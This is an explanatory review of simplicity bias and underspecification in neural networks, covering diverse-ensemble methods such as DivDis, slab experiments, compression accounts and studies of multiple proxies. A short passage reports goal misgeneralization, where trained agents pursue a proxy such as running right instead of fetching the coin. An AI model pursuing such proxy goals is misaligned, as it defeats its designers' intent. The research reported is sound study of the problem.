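# Simplicity bias and the number of diverse heads needed to reach a complex intended feature

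## Why a set of diverse models is trained at all

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained neural networks to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the labels in their training data. This causes problems when the designers intended the network to use a different feature, which is often the case. One remedy is to train a diverse ensemble, a set of models that all fit the same labels but differ from one another on other inputs, and then keep the model that behaves as intended. It is not obvious how many models this takes, especially when the intended feature is complex and many simpler features also fit the labels.

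Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the usual way to train a classifier, adjusts the network's parameters to minimize its average error on labeled examples. That error depends only on how well the network's outputs match the labels, not on which properties of the input the network uses to produce them.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard illustration, a photo collection in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. A network can reach a low training error by separating green landscapes from beige ones, but it will then fail on a cow on a beach. The animal's shape is the intended feature, the property that the designers want the model to use and that stays correct on new data. The background is a proxy, a property that predicts the training labels as well, or nearly as well, but fails on some new data. *Diversify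 and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses a stricter version in which every training cow stands on grass and every training camel on sand. The proxy then matches every training label, which is called complete correlation, so a background classifier and an animal classifier both have zero training error.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that detects pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in chest X-rays. Other researchers had trained the model on a public collection of 112,120 films. Doctors treat pneumothorax with a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on the film, and 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had one. When a radiologist went through the model's errors, many of the missed cases were patients without a drain. The model's AUC, a measure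 on which guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1, was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. This gap matters because the patients without drains are the untreated ones, whose lives may be in danger. The drain is strongly but not completely correlated with pneumothorax, and the AUC of 0.77 without it suggests that the model had also learned something about the lung.

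The general name for this problem is underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They compare it to a system with more unknowns than independent equations, where many solutions satisfy the equations equally well. Something arbitrary, such as the random seed that sets the network's initial weights, then determines which predictor training returns. Held-out testing cannot detect this problem because the held-out examples contain the same correlations as the training examples.

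D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, where a proxy carries extra information in the training data, so the best predictor on that data has to use it. Their example is the ink that doctors draw around suspicious skin lesions. The cow problem under complete correlation is pure underspecification, since a classifier based on shape would score perfectly. The drain seems to involve both, because it can reveal a pneumothorax that is hard to see on the film. The difference matters because a diverse ensemble searches among models that fit the training labels about equally well, so it misses the intended rule if that rule fits noticeably worse than the proxy.

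More data of the same kind does not help either. Some methods use differences in a proxy's reliability between data sources, for instance when cows stand on grass in 80% of the photos from one country and 90% from another. With complete correlation, there are no such differences. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) shows formally that if a proxy's relation to the label does not vary distinguishably between data sources, the stable features can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data.

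Training the same network several times with different seeds does not produce enough variety, because networks tend to learn simple features whatever the seed, and so the copies tend to share the same proxy. D'Amour and colleagues did find that changing the seed changes behaviour on specially designed tests, but these differences fall far short of covering the alternatives. Lee and colleagues tested repeated training on Waterbirds, a set of bird photos pasted onto land or water backgrounds, after removing every training photo in which bird and background did not match. They measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background where each method did worst. Two independently trained models reached 34.8%, which is worse than guessing, and choosing the better of the two with a few extra labels raised this to 36.0%. Two classifiers trained to differ, followed by the same kind of choice,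 reached 82.4%, so nearly all of the gain came from making the candidates different.

### Two stages

That last figure comes from a method called DivDis, short for the paper's title. Its network has a backbone, which turns the image into a list of numeric features, and heads, which are small classifiers that each turn that list into a label. Several heads can share one backbone. Other methods train entirely separate networks. In both cases, K is the number of heads or models.

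In the first stage, the heads learn to predict the training labels while giving different predictions on unlabeled data, ideally from the conditions in which the designers will use the model. DivDis trains all heads at once and penalizes statistical dependence between their predictions, while a rival method, D-BAT, adds models one after another. In the cow and camel case, the unlabeled photos would include cows on sand. One head can call such an animal a cow and another a camel, while both classify every training example correctly. Nobody needs to know which head is right at this stage.

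The unlabeled data must contain such photos. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) measures this with the spurious ratio, the share of a data set on which the proxy and the intended feature give the same label. If the correlation is complete (a ratio of 1) on the unlabeled data as well as the training data, a head that classifies by animal and a head that classifies by background agree on every available input, so rewarding disagreement cannot separate them.

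The second stage, disambiguation, uses extra information to pick one head. A label for one cow in the desert is enough to choose between animal and background. Lee and colleagues find the unlabeled inputs on which the heads disagree most, label a few of them (16 in most experiments), and keep the head with the most correct answers. They also consider labeling a random sample, or having a person inspect heat maps of the image regions each head depends on.

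This second stage is cheap, and it stays fairly cheap as K grows. Lee and colleagues prove that

m = 2(ln 2K − ln δ) / Δ²

randomly chosen labels suffice to find the best of K heads with probability at least 1 − δ, where Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the runner-up. Take Δ = 0.2 and δ = 0.05. The formula gives about 220 labels for 2 heads and about 390 for 64 heads, so 32 times as many heads cost less than twice as many labels. (A large ensemble may well contain near-copies of its best head, which shrinks Δ and inflates the bound, though picking a near-copy by mistake would do little damage.) Well-chosen labels go much further than random ones. On one image task with two heads, a single label was enough.

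The first stage must produce a suitable head because, as Benoit and colleagues point out, the second stage can only select from the K candidates it receives. Suppose ten heads use grass colour, sky colour, the line of the horizon and other aspects of the scenery, and none uses the animal. Selecting a head with labelled images of cows in the desert will then yield the least bad scenery classifier, and adding more labels will only make that choice more certain. An ensemble therefore needs coverage, meaning that at least one head implements the intended feature closely enough. To study coverage separately from selection, Benoit and colleagues assume oracle selection, in which they report the head that scores best on the test data as if the choice were always made correctly. These scores are an upper limit on what a user would get.

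### What the heads have to cover

Lee and colleagues describe the space of candidates with a near-optimal set. Let L(f) be the average error of a function f on the training distribution, and let ε be a small tolerance. The near-optimal set is

F^ε = { f : L(f) ≤ ε },

all the functions available to the learner that do well enough on data like the training data. Under complete correlation the proxy belongs to this set even at ε = 0. The tolerance lets in imperfect proxies as well: if one animal in a hundred stands on the wrong background, a background classifier errs 1% of the time and still qualifies at ε = 0.01.

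This set is usually infinite, because a tiny change in a network's weights gives a slightly different function. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, measure underspecification by counting only those ways of fitting the data that lead to different predictions outside the training distribution. Lee and colleagues similarly treat two functions as the same if they assign the same label to every unlabeled input. With two classes and n unlabeled inputs, this leaves at most 2ⁿ possible labelings. That number is finite, but a hundred inputs already allow about 10³⁰ labelings, and most of the ones that fit the training data may not correspond to any feature a person would recognise.

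A stripped-down example makes the counting concrete. Let each input consist of m binary cues, called a, b, c and so on. In the training data every cue equals the label, so the learner only ever encounters two patterns, all zeros and all ones. In the unlabeled data the cues combine freely and all 2ᵐ patterns occur. One cue is the intended feature and the rest are proxies. With m = 2, exactly four rules fit the training data perfectly:

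| a | b | Training label | Rule "a" | Rule "b" | Rule "a and b" | Rule "a or b" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | none | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | none | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With m cues, the training data fixes a rule's output on two patterns and leaves it free on the other 2ᵐ − 2, so the number of perfect rules is 2 to the power (2ᵐ − 2). There are 64 such rules for three cues, 16,384 for four and more than a billion for five, but only m of them use a single cue. Training one head for every perfect rule is infeasible beyond a few cues, so the method can work only if the heads settle on single cues much more often than they would by chance.

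The example has a counterpart in real images, a collage task that Lee and colleagues took from earlier work. Each input is a grid of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a photograph of an object. All four match the label in the training data but vary independently in the unlabeled data. Some cues are much harder to learn from than others. Lee and colleagues list upper bounds on accuracy of 99.7% for the digit, 89.7% for the house number, 77.4% for the clothing and 68.7% for the photograph.

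All the features that fit the training data can be ranked from simplest to most complex for a given learner. If a network finds cue a simplest, then b, then c, and the designers meant c, the intended feature has rank 3. This ordering makes it hard to say how large the number of heads, K, must be before one of them uses an intended feature of rank r. K = r would be enough if each head took up the next unused cue in order, but training the heads to fit the labels while disagreeing on unlabeled data does not by itself guarantee this.

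The order of the features depends on the learner and is hard to guess from a description of them. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, also trained agents on pictures of mazes with coloured shapes, across more than 100 training pipelines, but their agents tended to follow shape over colour. Designers who worked out r from one of these experiments would have got it wrong for the other.

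Langosco and colleagues' agent shows goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system stays competent in a new setting but pursues a proxy for the intended goal. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried the two-stage remedy on a game agent that had learned to run to the right instead of fetching the coin, which had always been there in training. Their company's proprietary algorithm produced two candidate goals, and a person chose between them. After further training towards the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels, compared with 59.1% for a standard agent. Two candidates could be enough because the experiment had one known proxy to separate from the coin, but Langosco and colleagues expect complex environments to contain many proxies, many of them easier to learn than the intended goal.

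## Evidence that networks learn the simplest predictive feature first

The clearest evidence for simplicity bias comes from artificial data. Nobody can list every feature that predicts the label in ordinary photographs, or say how simple each one is, so it is hard to tell which of them a network has not learned. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* by building inputs from features whose complexity they chose.

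### Straight cuts and slabs

Each input starts as a list of 50 numbers, each of which is a feature. In a linear feature, positive examples have values between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples have values between −1 and −0.1, so one cut at zero separates the classes. In a k-slab feature, the classes alternate along k stretches of the number line, so separating them takes k − 1 cuts. Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the fewest linear pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as the feature allows. That number is 1 for a linear feature, 4 for a 5-slab and 6 for a 7-slab.

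One of their data sets combines a linear feature with 49 5-slabs. Another combines a 5-slab with 49 7-slabs, so even its simplest feature is nonlinear. Every feature in both sets predicts the label perfectly, so a network could use any one of them or all 50. A random rotation then mixes the 50 numbers, so a network cannot read a feature from any single number.

To find out which features a trained network uses, Shah and colleagues randomize one group of features at a time. They replace each test example's value of a feature with the value from another test example drawn at random, so the feature keeps its usual range of values but is no longer related to the label. The network depends on the feature if its AUC then falls to 0.5, and does not use it if the AUC stays the same.

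On the first data set, the networks used only the linear feature. Randomizing it lowered the AUC from 1.00 to between 0.49 and 0.51 in fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. Randomizing all 49 slabs at once left the AUC at 1.00. The networks' raw scores also stayed essentially the same, although they could have shifted without changing any prediction. On the second data set, the networks likewise used only the 5-slab.

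The networks could learn the slabs. When Shah and colleagues removed the simplest feature and trained on the same number of examples, the networks reached 100% accuracy using the complex features. But with the simple feature present, a network with 2,000 hidden units still used only that linear feature, even when the data also contained 249 complex ones. The bias toward the simple feature also persisted when the researchers changed the optimizer, activation function, regularization or size of the initial weights.

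They repeated the test with images. Each image in their MNIST-CIFAR set stacks a handwritten digit on top of a small photograph. One class has a zero above a car, and the other has a one above a truck. Four standard image networks trained on 50,000 such images all reached almost perfect accuracy. Randomizing the digit reduced their AUC to between 0.50 and 0.52, while randomizing the photograph left it at 1.00. The networks could have used the photograph, since one of the four reached 95.4% accuracy when given only photographs. That is slightly below what the digit allows, so the two halves were not quite equally predictive in practice. The claim that the digit is simpler is based on intuition here, because nobody has counted the linear pieces that separate cars from trucks.

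Networks can keep relying on a simple feature even when it is clearly less predictive than the others. Shah and colleagues tested this by adding noise to the linear feature. For a tenth of the examples, its value carried no information about the label, which limited it to 95% accuracy, while 49 7-slabs still predicted every label. They trained six fully connected networks, tried 180 combinations of training settings for each, and kept the best. Test accuracy was still only 94% to 95%, and it fell to 50% when they randomized the linear feature. Accuracy on the training examples was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so the networks had mostly memorized the noisy examples instead of learning a slab. Ordinary training can therefore miss an intended feature that is five percentage points more accurate than a simpler one.

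### More copies and harder training

In experiments by Shah and colleagues, ensembles whose members differed only in their random seeds improved test accuracy when all the features were equally complex, but not when one feature was simpler than the rest. The first dataset contained only 5-slabs, with so few examples that a single network reached only about 75% on test data. Networks with different seeds used different slabs, and ensembles of five and ten networks improved on a single network by about 15% and 20%. The second dataset contained 7-slabs plus one linear feature that was uninformative for half of the examples. Every network used the linear feature and made the same mistakes, so ensembles of three, five and ten all stayed at 75%.

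The random seed therefore affects which of several equally simple features a network learns, but it does not make the network learn a more complex one. Training more copies may eventually produce a network that uses the intended feature if that feature is tied for simplest, but if it has rank 2, a tenth copy is no more likely to use it than the first.

Adversarial training is a more forceful attempt to make networks use complex features. It alters each training input slightly, in whatever way most increases the network's error, so that the network learns to withstand such changes. In principle this should work, because a network that uses many features is harder to fool than one that uses a single feature. Shah and colleagues tried it on data with ten 5-slabs and ten 7-slabs, with wider gaps between the classes in the 7-slabs. A network using all 20 features could have withstood changes of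 up to about 0.62, and one using only the 5-slabs up to 0.30. The larger of the networks they trained withstood changes of up to 0.25 using only the 5-slabs. Once the changes reached 0.30, where the 7-slabs became necessary, training broke down and accuracy fell to 50%.

The results on MNIST-CIFAR were similar. Adversarial training raised accuracy on altered images from almost zero to about 98% or 99% because the networks became much better at recognizing digits under attack, but they still ignored the photograph.

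### Why the simple feature wins

Shah and colleagues also prove a version of the effect for networks with one hidden layer. Their simplified data have a linear coordinate and a 3-slab coordinate, and all other coordinates are noise. The linear coordinate is 1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones. The 3-slab coordinate is 0 for negative examples and randomly either 1 or −1 for positive ones. After a short period of training on data with d coordinates, the network's weights on the linear coordinate are about √d times as large as its weights on the slab coordinate, ignoring logarithmic terms. The slab weights hardly change from their random starting values.

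Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, give an account of early training that helps to explain such a gap. They study networks of the same depth that start from very small weights. The output is then close to zero on every example, so each hidden unit receives almost the same training signal as it would if it were alone. A unit whose input weights point in direction v grows exponentially, at a rate given by the size of

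G(v) = (1/2n) Σ yᵢ max(v · xᵢ, 0),

provided that its output weight has the matching sign. This is half the average, over the n training examples, of the label (1 or −1) times the unit's response.

For the simplified data above, the formula gives 1/4 for a unit that responds to the linear coordinate. It gives 1/8 for a unit that responds to the slab, because half of the positive examples have a slab value of −1 and produce no response. Growth is exponential, so at twice the rate, the linear unit grows 10,000-fold in the time that the slab unit grows 100-fold. Training also soon turns the slab unit towards the linear coordinate, because the positive examples that it responds to have a positive linear coordinate too.

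Earlier proofs of simplicity bias mostly assumed that a linear boundary could separate the classes. Without this assumption, Tsoy and Konstantinov show that the hidden units that come to matter cluster in the few directions where the absolute value of G is greatest, and that these directions do not depend on the network's width. A wider network therefore gets more copies of the same few features. These results concern networks with one hidden layer and small initial weights, and extending them to deep networks is not straightforward.

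A network that learns a simple feature first might still learn a more complex one later. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) proves that in one setting this does not happen, provided that training converges. In that setting, the data's coordinates are independent given the label. Exactly one coordinate separates the classes linearly, and at least one other separates them with a more complicated boundary. The trained network depends only on the linear coordinate, however many complex coordinates there are.

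The proof relies on an earlier theorem that training in this setting leads to the network whose lowest score for the correct class, over all examples, is as high as possible for a given total amount of weight. Putting weight on a slab coordinate is an inefficient way to raise that lowest score, because positive examples lie on both sides of the negative ones and the weight raises the score of some while lowering the score of others. The theorem requires an infinitely wide network, a particular scale of initial weights and a linear feature with a sufficiently wide gap between the classes. The proof therefore shows that a network can leave out a complex feature permanently, but not that practical networks always do.

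Morwani and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in real images. They used a frozen ResNet-50, a standard image network pretrained on a large photo collection, to turn each image into 2,048 numbers. They then trained a small network with one hidden layer on those numbers and searched for a few directions in the 2,048-dimensional space that determined its predictions.

| Data set | Directions | Accuracy | Accuracy with all other directions randomized | Accuracy with these directions randomized |
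|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 1 | 93.1% | 89.9% | 49.5% |
| Imagenette, all classes | 10 | 79.5% | 75.9% | 9.3% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.9% | 91.5% | 62.5% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 1 | 99.7% | 94.2% | 55.2% |

On Waterbirds, three directions out of 2,048 account for nearly everything the network does. The other directions also contained predictive information. Morwani and colleagues removed the directions that the first network used and trained a second network on the same images, and it also reached high accuracy. Always guessing "land bird" scores above 50% on this dataset, because it contains more land birds than water birds.

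Independently trained networks made mostly the same mistakes here too. Morwani and colleagues measured the share of the more accurate network's mistakes that the other network avoided. On Waterbirds, this share was 2.9% for two independently trained networks and 14.5% when the second network could use only the directions left over from the first.

### What "simple" means

These studies do not all mean the same thing by "simple". The count of linear pieces is an exact measure, but it applies only to a feature that someone has already isolated and whose best boundary they know. That is possible for slabs but not for the shape of a cow. Morwani and colleagues call a network simple if its output depends on only a few directions in the input. Researchers can measure this on real data, but it describes the whole trained network and does not rank features that no network has learned yet.

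Another option is to rank features by when the network learns them during training, but timing depends on more than complexity. A network may learn even a very simple feature late if it appears in few training examples, because the feature then receives fewer updates.

Description length is a more general measure of simplicity. A rule is simple in this sense if a short message can convey it. The length of the shortest possible message can't be computed in general, and it wouldn't reflect which rules are easy for networks to learn. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, therefore estimate description length by training a network on a growing number of examples that contain only the feature in question. At each stage, they record how many bits it would take to encode the next label given the network's predictions. This number falls as the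 network learns. To get the description length, they subtract the final number of bits per label from the number for each example and add up the differences.

Suppose the number of bits needed to encode each label falls steadily from 1 to 0 over the first 200 examples. The excess is the area of a triangle, 200 × 1 / 2, so the rule is 100 bits long. If the same fall takes 2,000 examples, the rule is 1,000 bits long. A feature is therefore simple if a network can learn it from few examples.

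A task can be as simple as possible by its number of linear pieces and still have a long description length. Suppose a network must learn which of two sets a pattern belongs to, where each set contains ten random patterns of 32 black or white pixels. A single linear boundary can almost certainly separate 20 random patterns in 32 dimensions, so the task needs the fewest possible pieces. But the patterns have nothing in common, so the network has to learn each one separately, and the task's description length grows with every pattern added. In experiments by Marty and colleagues with patterns of this kind, networks began to use the patterns later when the sets were larger.

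### The trade between rules and labels

The purpose of measuring features in bits is to compare their complexity with their accuracy on one scale. Marty and colleagues treat learning as the problem of sending a list of labels to someone who already has the inputs. The sender first describes a rule and then corrects its errors. For N examples the total cost is

total = L + N × h,

where L is the length of the rule and h is the average number of bits needed to encode each label with the rule's help. Their hypothesis is that a trained network will use whichever feature has the lowest total. Moving from a simple rule to a complex one then pays only when

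N > (L_complex − L_simple) / (h_simple − h_complex).

In the cows and camels example, with invented lengths, the background rule takes 100 bits to describe and the shape rule takes 1,000. Shape always predicts the label, so its h is 0. The background matches the label in 90% of the photos, so encoding each label given the background takes 0.469 bits on average. With 1,000 photos, the background rule needs 100 + 469 = 569 bits in total, fewer than the 1,000 bits for shape. With 5,000 photos, it needs 2,445 bits, while shape still needs 1,000. The totals are equal at 900 / 0.469, or about 1,900 photos.

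The result depends heavily on how good the proxy is:

| Photos in which the background matches the label | Bits per label with the background rule | Photos needed before shape is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.469 | 1,900 |
| 99% | 0.081 | 11,100 |
| 99.9% | 0.011 | 78,900 |
| 100% | 0 | never |

With complete correlation, the extra 900 bits buy nothing, so shape is never worth its price.

A second proxy of intermediate complexity can delay the intended feature further, even if it doesn't match the label perfectly. Suppose coat colour matches the label in 99% of the photos and takes 300 bits to describe. The rule with the shortest total description then uses the background up to about 500 photos, coat colour from there to about 8,700, and shape only after that. Without coat colour, shape would have taken over at 1,900. The delay is more than fourfold because shape now has to improve on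 a better proxy than the background.

To test the hypothesis, Marty and colleagues made images of coloured handwritten digits and trained networks to decide whether each digit was below 5. The intended feature is the digit's shape, but its colour also matches the label in most images. In one experiment, colour matched the label 75% of the time and shape always did. Small networks used colour when they had few training examples and switched to shape when they had more.

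In a second experiment, the intended feature was in the middle of the ranking. Marty and colleagues flipped 15% of the labels, which limited shape to 85% accuracy, and balanced the colours so that colour alone did not predict the label. They also added a column of pixels at the edge of each image with one of 100 random patterns. Red indicated a high digit with half of the patterns and a low digit with the other half, so a network that memorized the patterns could combine them with colour to predict every label, including the flipped ones. At intermediate amounts of data, networks relied on shape, so a preference for simple features protected the intended one, but with a lot of data they switched to combining the patterns with colour.

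Across all variations in feature accuracy and number of patterns, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The formula predicts a sudden switch, but the real network changed gradually and used both features around the switching point. The evidence is limited to very small networks and simple images, because estimating L requires training a new network at every data size. The formula also compares rules that use entirely separate features, but features are rarely entirely separate in practice.

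In the noisy slab experiment of Shah and colleagues, networks given 40,000 examples relied on the linear feature even though the slab feature was more predictive. The linear feature was uninformative for a tenth of those examples, and each of their labels takes a full bit to encode, so using the linear rule leaves 4,000 bits to encode. Using the slab would compress the labels better only if its rule were less than 4,000 bits longer than the linear one. Nobody has measured this difference for these networks, so the result neither supports nor contradicts the compression account.

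### Features learned late and features never learned

"Simplest first" suggests that a network will learn the other features with more training, and whether this happens matters a good deal for an ensemble. If the network learns the intended feature late, the feature is already in the backbone, and a new head only has to read it out. Otherwise, the backbone has to learn the feature from scratch before a new head can read it out.

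Longer training did not help in the slab experiments. Shah and colleagues allowed up to 10 million updates in the noisy case, and the networks still did not use the slabs. This is probably because very little training signal remains to teach a network a second feature once the simple one lets it classify every example correctly with high confidence. With the usual loss function for two classes, each example's gradient is scaled by 1 / (1 + eᶻ), where z is the network's score in favour of the correct class. This factor is 0.5 at the start, when z is about 0, and about 0.00005 once the simple feature has brought z to 10, which is some 11,000 times smaller.

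Networks do eventually learn a complex feature when the simple one leaves errors. They did so in the colour experiment of Marty and colleagues, although those networks switched because they had more examples rather than because they trained longer on the same ones. Networks also learn the complex feature when each feature has its own label. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks on lists of 32 binary inputs to output both an easy feature, the value of one input, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even. The networks learned the easy feature almost immediately and the hard one much later, and eventually got both right on every test example.

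Even so, Lampinen and colleagues found that the easy feature explained far more of the variation in the network's last hidden layer than the hard feature did. Its share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was learning the hard feature. A plot of the two main directions of variation showed two clean clusters for the easy feature and almost no trace of the hard one, so someone who saw only that plot would conclude that the network had learned a single feature.

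Part of the imbalance comes from the order of learning. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature before adding the easy one, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. Another part arises because a network can compute a hard feature in many ways, and so spreads it over many intermediate patterns. When the researchers also counted all of these patterns and trained the hard feature first, the gap disappeared.

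The bias is not universal. In one set of images, residual networks, which have shortcuts between layers, learned colour faster than shape but used more of their representation for shape. One popular optimizer, combined with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, produced a slight bias towards the hard feature by the end. So how early a network learns a feature does not reliably predict how prominent that feature will be afterwards.

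A faint feature is still much more useful to a new head than an absent one. Lampinen and colleagues could flip a network's hard answer without affecting its easy one by shifting the hidden activations along the right direction, so the output layer was using the hard feature. Flipping the hard answer took a smaller shift than flipping the easy one, which may mean that a faint feature is also easier to disturb by accident. However, their networks had a separate output for each feature, so training pushed them to learn both. Training a backbone on one label that a proxy already predicts doesn't push it to learn the harder feature too.

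A pretrained backbone already contains features learned for other purposes. The small networks that Morwani and colleagues trained on such a backbone used between 1 and 10 of its 2,048 directions, but the remaining directions contained enough for a second network to do well. A feature missing from one network may therefore still be easy to obtain if the backbone contains it. In MNIST-CIFAR networks trained from scratch, however, the photograph had no influence on the output, and a head added to such a network might well have to learn the photograph's features from the beginning.

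Networks can also lose a feature they have learned. Shah and colleagues trained a network on 7-slabs alone until it classified perfectly, then replaced one of the slabs it was not using with a linear feature and continued training. The network still depended partly on the slabs but also began to use the linear feature. When they instead restarted from a blend of the trained weights and random weights that was at least half random, the network ended up using only the linear feature. Tsoy and Konstantinov find that simplicity bias grows stronger in the later stages of training on data where the label depends on whether two inputs differ. Their experiments on MNIST-CIFAR images support the idea that features from the middle of training transfer better to new tasks than features from the end, so new heads may work better on a backbone from somewhat earlier in training than on the same backbone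 trained until its loss is almost zero.

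## How many simpler proxies may come before the intended feature

If the intended feature has rank r, then r − 1 simpler features also fit the training labels, and a network will tend to learn one of them instead. Nobody has measured r for a practical task. Researchers have given reasons to expect either a large or a small r, and a few studies have counted proxies in real data.

### The argument from task complexity

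Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) argue in *Evading the Simplicity Bias* that harder tasks leave more room for proxies. When the intended rule is more complex, more patterns are simpler than it, so it is more likely that some of them predict the labels. Their example is visual question answering, where a network receives a photo and a written question about it. The intended rule involves understanding the question, recognizing the objects and relating the two. Any regularity in the wording of the questions or the colours of the photos could be simpler than that.

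This is an argument, not a measurement, and Teney and colleagues limit it themselves. Some researchers in language processing have proposed treating every simple correlation in a data set as probably spurious. Teney and colleagues think this rule of thumb may be useful in practice but can't hold for every task, because in some tasks the simple pattern is the one the designers intend.

The argument also has a counting version. Write every rule as a string of zeros and ones in some fixed code. There is one string of length zero, two of length one, four of length two and so on, so the number of strings shorter than L bits is

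1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᴸ⁻¹ = 2ᴸ − 1.

If the shortest description of the intended rule takes L bits, fewer than 2ᴸ rules can be simpler. This upper bound is about a million for L = 20 and about 10³⁰¹ for L = 1,000. It is useless as an estimate of how many proxies come before the intended rule, because most shorter strings describe nothing sensible, many describe the same rule as another string, and nearly all the remaining rules get the training labels wrong.

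Training examples quickly reduce the number of possible simpler proxies, at least those that fit by luck. A rule that is wrong on a fraction e of inputs fits N independent examples with probability (1 − e)ᴺ. For 2¹⁰⁰⁰ wrong rules with the same error rate, the last column of this table gives the number of examples needed to leave fewer than one on average.

| Share of inputs on which the rule is wrong | Chance that it fits 10,000 examples | Examples needed to remove 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such rules |
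|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰ | 1,000 |
| 1% | about 10⁻⁴⁴ | 69,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 22,000 | 693,000 |
| 0.01% | 37% | 6.9 million |
| 0% | 100% | no number is enough |

If two classes are equally common, a rule unrelated to the label is wrong half the time, so each example eliminates about half of the unrelated rules that remain. A thousand examples can therefore eliminate nearly all of 2^1000 such rules, which is as many as a thousand bits can describe. A data set of ordinary size is thus enough to rule out even an astronomical number of rules that have nothing to do with the label.

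The last row is the problem, because the way a dataset is collected can make a proxy match the label on every photo. For example, someone might download all the cow photos from one website and all the camel photos from another. If the first site adds a thin border, compresses its files heavily and saves them in one size, and the second does none of these, then border, compression and size each match every label. The probability that each proxy fits all N photos is 1 to the power N, which is 1 however large N is, so downloading more photos from the same two sites removes none of them. All three are probably simpler than the shape of a cow.

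Proxies of this kind can also be combined. If there are ten of them at 100 bits each, and shape takes 1,000 bits, then "border and heavy compression" also fits every photo and is still much shorter than shape. Joining two to eight of the ten with "and" gives 1,002 more rules, each of which leaves at least 200 bits for encoding the "and"s before it is as long as shape. Whether these rules should count separately in the ranking depends on the learner. A method that keeps finding new combinations of the same ten proxies could use up many heads before it gets to shape.

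The table also assumes that a learner drops a rule at its first mistake, which networks don't do. Shah and colleagues' networks kept using a linear feature that was wrong on one example in twenty. In real training, networks are therefore more likely to keep an imperfect proxy than the count implies.

### Proxies found in real data

Most standard test sets for this problem contain one known proxy. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, looked for several at once, starting with ImageNet, the most popular benchmark in computer vision, which contains photos in 1,000 classes. Earlier work had shown that networks trained on ImageNet rely on backgrounds and surface texture. Li and colleagues found a third proxy in the "carton" class, where many training photos have a watermark across the middle with the name of a carton factory or one of its workers in Chinese characters.

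To measure its effect, they laid a transparent watermark over every test image. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4% across all classes, but rose by 40 percentage points on cartons. The other networks also lost accuracy, by 10.7 points on average. The watermark's wording did not have to match the training photos, so the networks were responding to its presence. The watermark had been in one of the most closely studied data sets in the field, which suggests that less studied ones contain proxies that nobody has noticed.

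Three known proxies do not give the intended feature a rank of 4, because none of them fits all the labels on its own, and a watermark helps with one class in a thousand. The finding shows that proxies come in groups and that people overlook some of them, but it doesn't establish how many a typical label has.

Li and colleagues also built UrbanCars, a data set with two controlled proxies. The task is to tell city cars, such as hatchbacks, from country vehicles, such as trucks. The background matches the label in 95% of the training images, and so does an object next to the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The two proxies are independent given the label, so both match in 90.25% of the images and neither matches in 0.25%.

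An ordinary network reached 97.6% accuracy on images with the same mixture. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 points when only the background was wrong, by 11.2 points when only the object was wrong, and by 69.2 points when both were wrong, far more than the two separate drops combined. The network also learned the proxies in order. After one pass through the training data, its predictions agreed with the background on 82.6% of the validation images and with the object on 60.6%. After the second pass, both figures were about 71%.

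The study's title refers to Li and colleagues' finding that suppressing one proxy can make a model rely more on another. One method they tested resamples the training images so that a labelled proxy no longer predicts the class. When they labelled only the object, a wrong object no longer reduced accuracy, but the accuracy drop from a wrong background grew from about 15 points to 60. When they labelled both proxies, the drops shrank to 4.7 points for the background and 0.3 for the object, although overall accuracy also fell to 71.1%.

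Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains both patterns with a linear model in which every feature casts a vote. In one version of the model, a feature that matches the label with probability p gets a vote of

log( p / (1 − p) ),

and the classifier adds up the votes for each class. A proxy that is right 95% of the time has a vote of 2.94. An intended feature that the network reads correctly 98% of the time has a vote of 3.89, so it wins against one such proxy and loses to two, which add up to 5.89. This would produce small losses when one proxy is wrong and a large loss when both are.

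The intended feature is certain to win only if its vote is larger than the combined vote of all the remaining proxies. If each proxy is 95% reliable, the intended feature must be more than 95% reliable to beat one, 99.7% to beat two and 99.985% to beat three. This version of the model treats all features as equally easy to read, so enough proxies can outvote a more reliable feature even if none of them is simpler.

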